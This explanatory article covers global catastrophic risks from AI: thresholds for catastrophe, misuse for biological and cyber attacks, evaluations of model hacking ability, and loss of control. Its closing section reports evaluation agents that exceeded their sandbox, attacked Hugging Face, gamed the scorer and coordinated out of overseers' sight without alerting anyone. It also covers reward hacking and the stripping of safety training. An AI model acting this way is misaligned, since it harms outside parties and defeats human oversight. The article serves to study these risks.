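# Global Catastrophic Risks from AI to International Stability and Development, and the Institutions Proposed to Reduce Them

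## What counts as a global catastrophe, and what it would put at risk

Global catastrophic risk is the possibility of an event or process that seriously damages human well-being across the world. The term covers pandemics, nuclear war and large asteroid impacts, and since the 2000s researchers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). People might use AI to build weapons, states and companies might hand decisions to it faster than they can check them, and AI systems might act in ways nobody intended. Because such harm would cross borders, many proposals for reducing the risk involve international institutions, from scientific panels to treaties with inspectors.

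Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model is a very large set of numbers that a developer adjusts by training on text, images and other data until the output is useful. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software or answer a question about viruses, so nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with it.

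An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human direction. For example, where a chatbot can suggest a correction to a faulty program, an agent can open the files, change them, run the tests, read the errors and try again. The Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, gives an early example from 2023. A month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, a developer used it to run an agent called ChaosGPT and gave the agent the goal of destroying humanity. Choosing its own steps, the agent compiled research on nuclear weapons and wrote some tweets, but it lacked the ability to do more.

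### How large is a global catastrophe?

In *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008) conceded that the term "global catastrophic risk" had no sharp definition. They did not count an earthquake that kills 10,000 people or costs 10 billion dollars as a global catastrophe, but they did count a pandemic that kills 10 million people or costs 10 trillion dollars, even if some region escapes it. They deliberately left the thousandfold range between those points vague. By this standard, global catastrophes have happened many times. Their examples include the Black Death, the Taiping Rebellion, the two world wars and the famine of China's Great Leap Forward.

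Other researchers have since proposed much higher thresholds. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, trace a threshold of 10 per cent of the world's population to a 2016 report for the Global Challenges Foundation, and one of 25 per cent to a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, who wanted to distinguish unprecedented disasters. In a population of about eight billion, 10 per cent means 800 million deaths, eighty times the 2008 figure. COVID-19 killed somewhere between 7 and 20 million people, so it meets the 2008 threshold on the higher estimates but falls far below the later ones. Even the influenza of 1918, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4 per cent of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani call the 10 per cent figure arbitrary and the 2008 figures relatively arbitrary. That is fair, but an arbitrary threshold is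 still usable if everyone knows which one is being applied.

The United States Congress defined global catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, now part of the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, it means the risk of something grave enough to "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), as introduced that June, had slightly wider wording, "harm, set back, or destroy". The change probably matters little, since whatever destroys civilization also harms it. The Act's examples include pandemics and supervolcanoes. They don't name AI, but they end with "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report on these risks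 every ten years, which is a long interval for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Each report must include expert estimates for the next thirty years. The department has published its first assessment, as Pielke notes in *Global Existential Risks*.

### Where existential risk begins

Existential risks are the most severe global catastrophic risks because they could cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes them as risks that threaten humanity's entire future. The survivors of a plague that killed a tenth of the world's people could rebuild and prepare better for the next one, but humanity could not recover from an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom and Cirkovic conclude that societies have to deal with such risks before any of them occurs.

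The American definition is narrower, because under the Act existential risk means only extinction. If some millions of people lived on in permanent servitude, that would be an existential catastrophe for Bostrom but a global catastrophe under the Act. Philosophers who prefer the broad meaning still disagree about its details. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether to define the loss by how the future actually turns out or by how far humanity's prospects fall at the time. If the loss is defined by prospects, a further question is whether to count lost expected value or lost potential. After a disaster that left recovery possible but very unlikely, most of the expected value would be gone but the potential would remain.

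Bostrom and Cirkovic point out that how much worse an existential catastrophe would be than a recoverable one depends on how much weight one gives to people who might live in the future. Governments do not need to settle that question before they cooperate, because preventing 10 million deaths would be reason enough.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A threshold sets how bad an outcome must be, but not how likely it is. Baum (2009), in his review of the 2008 volume, gives the usual definition of risk as probability multiplied by magnitude, so a 1 per cent chance of 10 million deaths is as large a risk as the certainty of 100,000. Researchers can estimate the probability of an asteroid impact from craters and telescope surveys. Bostrom and Cirkovic see no rigorous way to estimate the probability of a terrorist attack with a biological weapon, or of a worldwide totalitarian regime, and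 analysts rely on plausibility, analogy and judgement. Bostrom and Cirkovic argue that it would be a mistake to study only the risks with good data, because some of the largest risks lack it. Forecasts of AI catastrophe also lack a rigorous basis and rely on plausibility, analogy and judgement.

Disaster researchers divide risk differently. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023), a briefing for the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction prepared with the International Science Council, uses three components, each of which can be a place to intervene. A hazard is a process, phenomenon or activity that may cause harm. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and production in its path. Vulnerability is the set of conditions that makes them susceptible to it. In a flood, the hazard is the rising river, the exposure is the houses on the plain, and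 the vulnerability is the lack of a dyke and a warning.

Stauffer and colleagues asked experts which of 302 catalogued hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. The catalogue did not include AI, and respondents pointed out the gap. The briefing therefore treats AI, like climate change, as a process that can create, change or amplify other hazards, as well as exposures and vulnerabilities, rather than as one more hazard. For example, AI might add to the hazards hospitals face by helping someone design a pathogen. If thousands of hospitals come to run on the same AI software, they are all exposed to a single fault. If their staff forget how to work without it, the hospitals become more vulnerable.

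The survey shows which routes to catastrophe specialists find credible, but it is weak evidence of how likely they are. It drew on 254 responses, and few people assessed some of the hazards. For example, all respondents who assessed international armed conflict agreed that it can escalate, but there were only 26 of them.

The scheme does help explain disagreements over probabilities. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from large volcanic eruptions this century at 1 in 10,000. Sundaram and Mani report that two critics put it as high as 1 in 6. Much of this disagreement is about what to count. Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe. The figure of 1 in 6 per century, which Stauffer and colleagues also use, is the chance of an eruption of magnitude 7 or greater. It covers only the hazard, not who is exposed or how well they would cope. Ord's figure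 of 1 in 10 this century for AI that does not share human goals is also for existential catastrophe. Ord says all of his estimates are significantly uncertain, and critics object that they are subjective and do not take enough account of the evidence.

### What "stable development" can mean

Stable development is continued economic and social progress among states that remain at peace and can still settle disputes through working institutions. It has three parts, which can fail separately. The first is economic and social progress, which covers incomes, health and schooling. The second is strategic stability, in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first in a crisis or to race for arms. The third is a working international order, made up of the treaties, courts and organisations through which states deal with one another. Stauffer and colleagues likewise list economies, international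 relations and global security separately among the things a global catastrophe could damage.

A financial shock can harm development without threatening international stability. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes how, on 6 May 2010, one large sell order and the trading algorithms that reacted to it erased almost a trillion dollars from the value of American shares in less than half an hour. Prices recovered, but a lasting loss could have set growth back by years without giving any nuclear power a reason to launch a first strike.

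Strategic stability can fail while the economy is doing well. In 1962, while factories and trade were running as usual, American depth charges shook a Soviet submarine near Cuba. Its captain believed that war had begun and wanted to launch a nuclear torpedo, but an officer on board, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed the launch.

The international order can weaken without a crisis. In the early 2000s, states failed to agree on a system for checking compliance with the treaty against biological weapons. Neither economic growth nor nuclear deterrence suffered, but states still had no way to settle suspicions about each other's laboratories.

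Stability also does not guarantee well-being. A tyranny ruling the whole world would have no rivals and might keep the economy growing, but Bostrom and Cirkovic count it among the possible global catastrophes.

When governments promise to give up a weapon, each has only the others' word for it, and the people who gave that word leave office. Institutionalisation means turning the promise into rules, procedures and bodies that outlast them. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) describes two treaties that each ban a whole class of weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation with around 500 staff, an annual budget of around 70 million euros and a system of inspections. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention has a support unit of three people and no inspections (the figures date from 2019). A state that suspects its neighbour of making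 nerve gas can therefore turn to a standing inspectorate, but there is no such body for a state that suspects its neighbour of growing anthrax.

An institution's effectiveness depends on more than staff and money. Rhodes and Kemp also report that states interpret the chemical treaty's exception for law enforcement differently, and that the norm against biological weapons has stayed strong without inspectors. Some institutions do not carry out inspections, such as the scientific panel on AI that the United Nations has set up to give governments common findings. Rhodes and Kemp use the term "regime complex" for several bodies that cover one subject with no body above them, as is the case for most global risks.

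### Two ways of sorting the risks from AI

Chin compares earlier overviews of catastrophic AI risk and finds their categories fairly subjective. They are, but they also affect which remedies come to mind. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety sort the risks by source. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, sort them first by the AI's capability and then by whose action or failure causes the disaster. They distinguish three main levels of capability. Narrow AI may outperform people in one domain but cannot improve itself. Young AI is somewhat above human level and already self-improving. Mature AI has taken over the Earth. They also define catastrophe more strictly, as human extinction or the end of civilisation. The table pairs Hendrycks and colleagues' four sources with their approximate equivalents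 in Turchin and Denkenberger's classification.

| Source of the risk | What goes wrong | Nearest place in the grid by capability |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause widespread harm, for instance with an engineered virus | Narrow AI in the hands of terrorists or hostile states |
| AI race | Competing states and companies deploy systems too early and give up control to them | Any level; harm from the interaction of many parties, or from people who accept a small chance of disaster for gain |
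| Organisational failure | A developer with poor safety practice has an accident, a leak or a theft | Mostly narrow AI; human error |
| Rogue AI | A system pursues flawed goals, seeks power or deceives its overseers | Young and mature AI whose goals differ from human ones |

Sorting by source shows who would have to act: health authorities for engineered viruses, company boards for sloppy safety practices, and governments for a race. But the sources overlap, and one disaster can have all three. For example, a race can make a company careless, which can allow thieves to steal a model and sell it to a terrorist.

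Sorting AI risks by capability shows when a safeguard stops being the right one. Turchin and Denkenberger expect that methods for controlling a superintelligent system would probably not work on narrow AI, where the danger comes mainly from the humans who use it. But their levels of capability depend on a forecast. They took their dates from a 2017 survey that gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, and they assumed steady progress towards a machine that improves itself. Today's frontier models don't fit these levels well, because they are far too broad to be narrow AI and the next level is a system that already fights for its own survival. Sorting risks by source is a safer guide for decisions about institutions because it doesn't require a timetable.

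### Three test cases

Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack shuts down a large country's electricity grid for several weeks. The American Act would call this a "catastrophic incident", a category for extreme disruption in an area, including disruption with a sustained national impact. It is not a global catastrophe, because the setback is not global. But the attack might also fit the Act's category of "global catastrophic and existential threats", which covers anything that may cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure and does not require that infrastructure to be worldwide. Bostrom and Cirkovic also use global scale as a criterion, but their list of past catastrophes includes a famine in a single country.

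A national power cut is better classed as a hazard from which a global catastrophe could start. Stauffer and colleagues include infrastructure disruption among their ten hazards that could escalate, partly because failures in one region can spread through connected systems. Turchin and Denkenberger give a usable test for cyberattacks. A malicious program becomes a global risk if the hardware it attacks is used worldwide, or if that hardware can itself act globally, as nuclear weapons can. An attack on a grid control device might pass this test if fifty countries use the device, but would fail it if only one does.

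An engineered pandemic is the easiest of the three to classify, although engineering a pathogen does not by itself make the result a global catastrophe. According to Chin, the anthrax letters of 2001 came from someone with sophisticated equipment and real skill, yet they killed five people and infected 17 others. A pathogen that spread from person to person and killed 10 million would meet the 2008 threshold. To meet the 10 per cent threshold, it would have to kill on the order of a hundred times as many people as COVID-19 did. Stauffer and colleagues consider engineered pandemics less likely than natural ones but potentially worse, since a designer could aim for faster spread or resistance to vaccines. The claim that a pandemic could cause human extinction is much stronger, and Sundaram and Mani observe that a probability alone, such as Ord's, does not explain how a pandemic would kill everyone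 or which other failures would have to come first.

The third case is a slow loss of political control, in which people and their governments lose the ability to steer their societies and no single disaster marks the change. Death counts would not capture it, and the American Act covers it poorly because it refers to "events or incidents". Chin's definition of catastrophic risk can include it, since it covers severe disruption of the global social and political order, and Sundaram and Mani question whether a catastrophe has to be sudden. A definition that covers processes as well as events would include this case, provided that the damage is serious and worldwide. If the loss were permanent, it could even be existential. But such a definition is vague, because without a date or a death toll, people who disagree about politics will also disagree about whether the catastrophe has happened.

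## Deliberate misuse: biological, chemical and cyber attacks

The argument that AI makes deliberate catastrophes more likely has four premises: some people want to cause mass harm, lack of skill is mostly what stops them, AI can supply that skill, and defences won't improve as fast as attackers' abilities. If all four are true, the danger grows even if nobody's intentions get worse. The evidence for these premises is uneven and differs a good deal between biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

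### Why small chances add up

The Center for AI Safety argues that once many people have access to a powerful technology, a single person can do great harm. Suppose that 100 people or groups try to cause a catastrophe, each with an independent 0.1% chance of succeeding in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. With 200 such actors it is about 18%, and with 100 actors over ten years it is about 63%.

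Nobody knows the real numbers, so this calculation is useful only for showing which ones matter. When each actor's chance of success is this small, the overall risk of a successful attack depends almost entirely on the total of those chances. It therefore makes little difference whether AI doubles the number of capable actors or doubles each one's chance of success. One group with a 10% chance is about as dangerous as 100 groups with a 0.1% chance each.

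The assumption that the actors are independent matters much more. If all 100 rely on the same trick to get round one company's safeguards, they will tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, the chance that any of them succeeds in a given year falls from 9.5% to 0.1%, although a single year could then bring 100 attacks. The assumed 0.1% annual chance for each actor matters just as much as independence. If the true chance is one in a million, the chance that any of the 100 succeeds is only 1 in 10,000 per year.

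### Who would try

The historical record on intent is mixed. The Center for AI Safety counts at least 15 countries that had biological weapons programmes in the 20th century, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. But a government that wants such weapons may not want a pandemic, since it could not keep a contagious virus out of its own cities. The 2001 anthrax letters show that a skilled individual will sometimes attack, though on a small scale.

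Cyberattackers are far more numerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026 and classed 80 of them as nationally significant, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. Very few of these attackers can have wanted a global catastrophe, because thieves need working banks and spies need the target's network to stay up. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. So AI should lead to more of the attacks that already happen. The number of people who would attempt something much worse is the least certain figure in the argument.

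### What AI adds in a laboratory

The most direct evidence on biological skill comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions on laboratory tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of model behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff judging the results did not know who had used AI.

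Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More than 90% of the participants failed even with a fully equipped laboratory and as many attempts as they liked, which supports the premise that skill is a barrier. The result also counts against the claim that AI removes that barrier.

However, nine successes are too few to support firm conclusions. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74, which would mean AI made success about a quarter less likely, to 2.62.

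If the 0.1% chance in the calculation above rose 1.4-fold, the yearly chance of at least one success would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. At the top of the interval, it would be about 23%. This comparison is rough because the estimate is for a single task, and a real attack would require a series of tasks, over which a modest advantage could compound.

In the trial, participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner, and a larger share of them than of the group without AI reached each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers monitored. They had more trouble with the genetic assembly task, for which the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A video can show what healthy cells look like, which is hard to learn from text.

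AI helps novices much more with work on a computer than with work in a laboratory, so a high test score is little evidence of what a novice can do there. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with LLMs answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices with only the internet. The headline figure of 4.16 times appears to be an odds ratio, and the ratio of the success rates is about 3.5. AI made no clear difference on one set of long-form virology questions.

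These results may not fully apply to a real attacker. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which would make an attack harder. But a real group might have years to practise, and its members might already know some biology. The models also date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case. The trial is therefore not proof that the models of late 2026 are safe.

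Developers must make this judgement each time they release a model, and they explain it in safety documents called system cards. They compare the model with thresholds, the levels of capability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. There are typically two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one is the ability to help people with basic training make a known weapon, and the higher one is the ability to help experts make a new one. The trial is relevant only to the lower threshold, because none of its participants were experts. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic among the knowledge-based assessments that may overstate how much a model helps in a laboratory. A developer that relies on such tests may declare a threshold crossed too early, which is safer than declaring it too late.

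A threshold that triggers safeguards is useful only if those safeguards work. OpenAI says in its system card for GPT-6 Astra that it trained the model to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests (those with both peaceful and harmful uses) from users the company considers high risk. Such refusals would have blocked some of the help that the trial's participants received.

The evidence on chemical weapons is more anecdotal. The Center for AI Safety points to researchers who in 2022 repurposed a drug-discovery system and generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents in a few hours. To turn one of these molecules into a weapon, someone would still have to make it, survive handling it and deliver it. Chemicals also don't spread from person to person, so an attacker would need enormous quantities to kill 10 million people, the lowest threshold for a global catastrophe.

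### What AI can do on a network

A cyberattack requires no physical work, so an AI agent can carry it out as well as supply the knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measures this ability with simulated company networks. Taking over one of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported better results for a newer version of the model, which also finished "Cooling Tower", a simulation focused on industrial equipment.

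AISI had planted weaknesses in both networks for an attacker to find. For its next test, Zero Energy, it added stronger security controls and did not plant a way in. The goal was to gain administrative control of the network's research section. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

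| Reported | Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (a fault cut short a twelfth) |
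| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took about 15 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI's chief executive admitted the institute had expected the test to hold for much longer.

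Sources disagree about whether this counts as a leap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues in *The AI Security Landscape* that the models of spring 2026 followed a longstanding trend. AISI's measurements don't fit that claim well. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above that trend. AISI could not tell whether they were the start of a faster trend, partly because they succeeded at almost all of its longest tasks. Defenders have little time in either case, because the length of tasks models can complete is doubling every few months.

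On 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A model meets that threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working ways to exploit them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, the model broke out of a hardened browser's protections and, in a separate test, took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

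OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It had already paused some training after agents in one of its evaluations broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to defeat its safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve requests still succeeded, and an attacker can try more than once. OpenAI relies on additional filters and account monitoring to catch requests the model does not refuse.

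Irregular, an outside evaluator, was a little more reserved. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds a meaningful risk to real systems but no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both assessments may be right about the systems they cover. Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, where Astra scored 52% and its predecessor 51%.

### What the simulations leave out

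Detection is the main thing missing from AISI's tests. The networks of April and May had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or other response to an intrusion. It also had no ordinary users or cloud services, and AISI switched off a Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in the set-up let the models reach internal services that they should have had to break into, though they still had no passwords. AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, which a customer could not do. For these reasons, the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

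In some ways, AISI's test may understate the threat to real networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh observed that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. With more money or a human guide, the models might also do better than they did in AISI's test.

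But none of these tests measured a catastrophe, since control of one company's network is not in itself a global risk. In late 2026, an attack that Engadget describes as AI-powered disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions for days. The disruption was serious nationally but far below any threshold for a global catastrophe.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports some sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch brought no cyber catastrophe. This counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term, because even with a 9.5% yearly risk, most years would pass without a catastrophe.

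### Whether defences keep up

In cybersecurity, defenders can use the same models as attackers. Over two weeks, AISI staff used frontier models to search a test copy of the institute's research platform for configuration errors, and AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. Willison (2026) relays the writer Drew Breunig's argument that security now depends mainly on whether a defender spends more on finding flaws than attackers will. This favours a large software company, which can find a flaw once and send the repair to every customer, and is much worse for a hospital whose old equipment nobody can update.

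The NCSC now wants organisations to fix security flaws within hours instead of days. ITPro reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. Those attackers evidently already had enough skill to get in, and much of the remedy is routine maintenance that organisations have put off for years.

Biological defence is slower than cyber defence because people have to test a vaccine, manufacture it and persuade others to take it. Meanwhile, the cost of making genetic material to order halves about every 15 months, and the Center for AI Safety warns that benchtop machines can let buyers avoid the screening that commercial suppliers carry out. The premise that defence lags behind attack is therefore strongest in biology, but the evidence that AI supplies the skill for an attack is weaker there than in cybersecurity.

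### Why one country's controls may not protect it

A government can require the companies on its territory to monitor their users, and a company can close an account or withdraw a model. These controls stop working when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. An attacker could use a model published in China against a British hospital, and safeguards on American models would do little to prevent it.

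Open models have so far been less capable than the best closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The leading open model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's testers, who repeated a request a few times when the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused it.

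This measurement covers only cyber skills, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. It also compares the open models with closed ones from before the jump of April 2026, and that jump may take longer to copy. Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), on another Chinese open-weight model. According to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Haigh still expects open models to reach Astra's level during 2027.

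The Center for AI Safety wants developers to prove that the risk is minimal before they release a model openly. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that such restrictions can make the world less safe. Most countries cannot train a frontier model, and for many of them open models are the main way to get AI that they control themselves. If governments restrict open models without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to informal channels and foreign providers, where nobody can see what they are doing. He also points out that safeguards can be removed from closed models. Researchers stripped the safety training from one through OpenAI's own customisation service, using ten examples and spending less than 20 cents.

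Gomes is right that a ban in one country would leave copies in circulation everywhere else. His evidence that restriction drives people out of sight is less convincing, because it concerns chip smugglers and office workers who use forbidden chatbots, not people who intend to kill. The comparison with closed models also omits that a company can fix a flaw in its own service but cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Gomes does not defend unrestricted release, and he concedes that it lets users remove safeguards. He would put controls in the chips that run the models and have an international body oversee them, but that would do little about the smaller models that already run on ordinary computers.

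Developers can also publish a model without some of its dangerous skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to the model that AISI had tested. On the company's own test, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the precautions. Nobody outside the company has verified those figures, and Moonshot says the filtered model is still better at hacking than the one it replaces. A rival with a comparable model could also publish it unfiltered.

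## Loss of human control over AI systems

Loss of control is a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, as defined by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). It can occur even if nobody intends harm, whereas an engineered virus or a cyberattack on a power grid normally starts with a person who does.

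The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, names three conditions that could together cause a loss of control. The system has a misaligned goal, meaning one that conflicts with what its developers or users intend, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its environment lets it do so. ChaosGPT, a 2023 agent that a developer told to destroy humanity, had a dangerous goal and an internet connection but lacked the capability. A highly capable agent with a misaligned goal could do little on a computer with no connection to anything else. Addressing any one of the conditions, through better training, limits on capability or tighter isolation, could therefore reduce the risk.

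### How training can produce unintended goals

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training adjusts the model to make behavior that led to a high score more likely. But the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, and an agent can sometimes score well without doing the intended task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly hitting the same targets for points, without ever finishing the race.

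Impossible tasks strengthen a model's incentive to take shortcuts. Suppose that a model solves a task honestly with probability p, and that a shortcut gets a passing score with probability q. If the model takes the shortcut in a share c of its attempts, its average score is (1 − c)p + cq, which rises with c whenever q is greater than p. On an impossible task p is zero, so training can reward only shortcuts that sometimes work. Stricter graders lower q, but rarely to zero. The other remedy is to give models credit for honestly reporting that a task is broken. OpenAI now says it is expanding its use of graders that do this.

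Habits that training rewards on one task can carry over to others. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes goals at several levels: succeeding at the current task, repeating kinds of action that worked before, and gaining capabilities that help with tasks in general. The last causes the most concern because access to more computers is useful for almost any task.

"Goal" here means an outcome that a system's actions consistently work towards, whether or not the system experiences wanting it. Some commentators think that even careful writers slip into implying that systems do have such experiences. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, Haldar would prefer something like an air-crash report to an account of agents "giddy with excitement", and Ann Dooms, a professor at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has criticised the same style. The objection is fair, but it does not reduce the safety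 problem. According to the panel's brief, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, developers can often reduce ordinary mistakes by making a system more competent. More competence can make things worse if the system is working towards the wrong outcome.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The company runs such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs before release, so it had switched off some of the protections in the versions its customers use. Many of the tasks may have no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later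 discussed with one another.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were meant to work in isolation. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used an internal software store as an unauthorised message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

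The agents found previously unknown flaws in shared software, reached the internet, took over a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) belonging to another company's customer, and used it as a base for the attack. They divided the work among themselves, and a few assigned tasks to hundreds of others.

The accounts give different dates, partly because they count different things:

- Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) places the hack between May and July. OpenAI's timeline does show a first message between agents on 12 May, but the agents entered Hugging Face's systems only in July.
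- Wijk and colleagues date the attack itself from 11 July, although agents had obtained and shared Hugging Face users' login details the day before.
- The agents' activity crashed the software store on 4 July, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which also wiped an earlier message board. Wijk and colleagues date the switch to a new store to 6 July, while OpenAI's timeline lists the rebuilding under 8 July. A new board appeared on 8 July in both accounts.

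Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked primarily to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that the scorer would also examine the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were mainly looking for solutions or for records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, and the two motives are hard to separate. The attack was unnecessary for either purpose, because the agents could already produce the flags and OpenAI's version of the test did not check how they had obtained them.

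Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part, but more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack joined in. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

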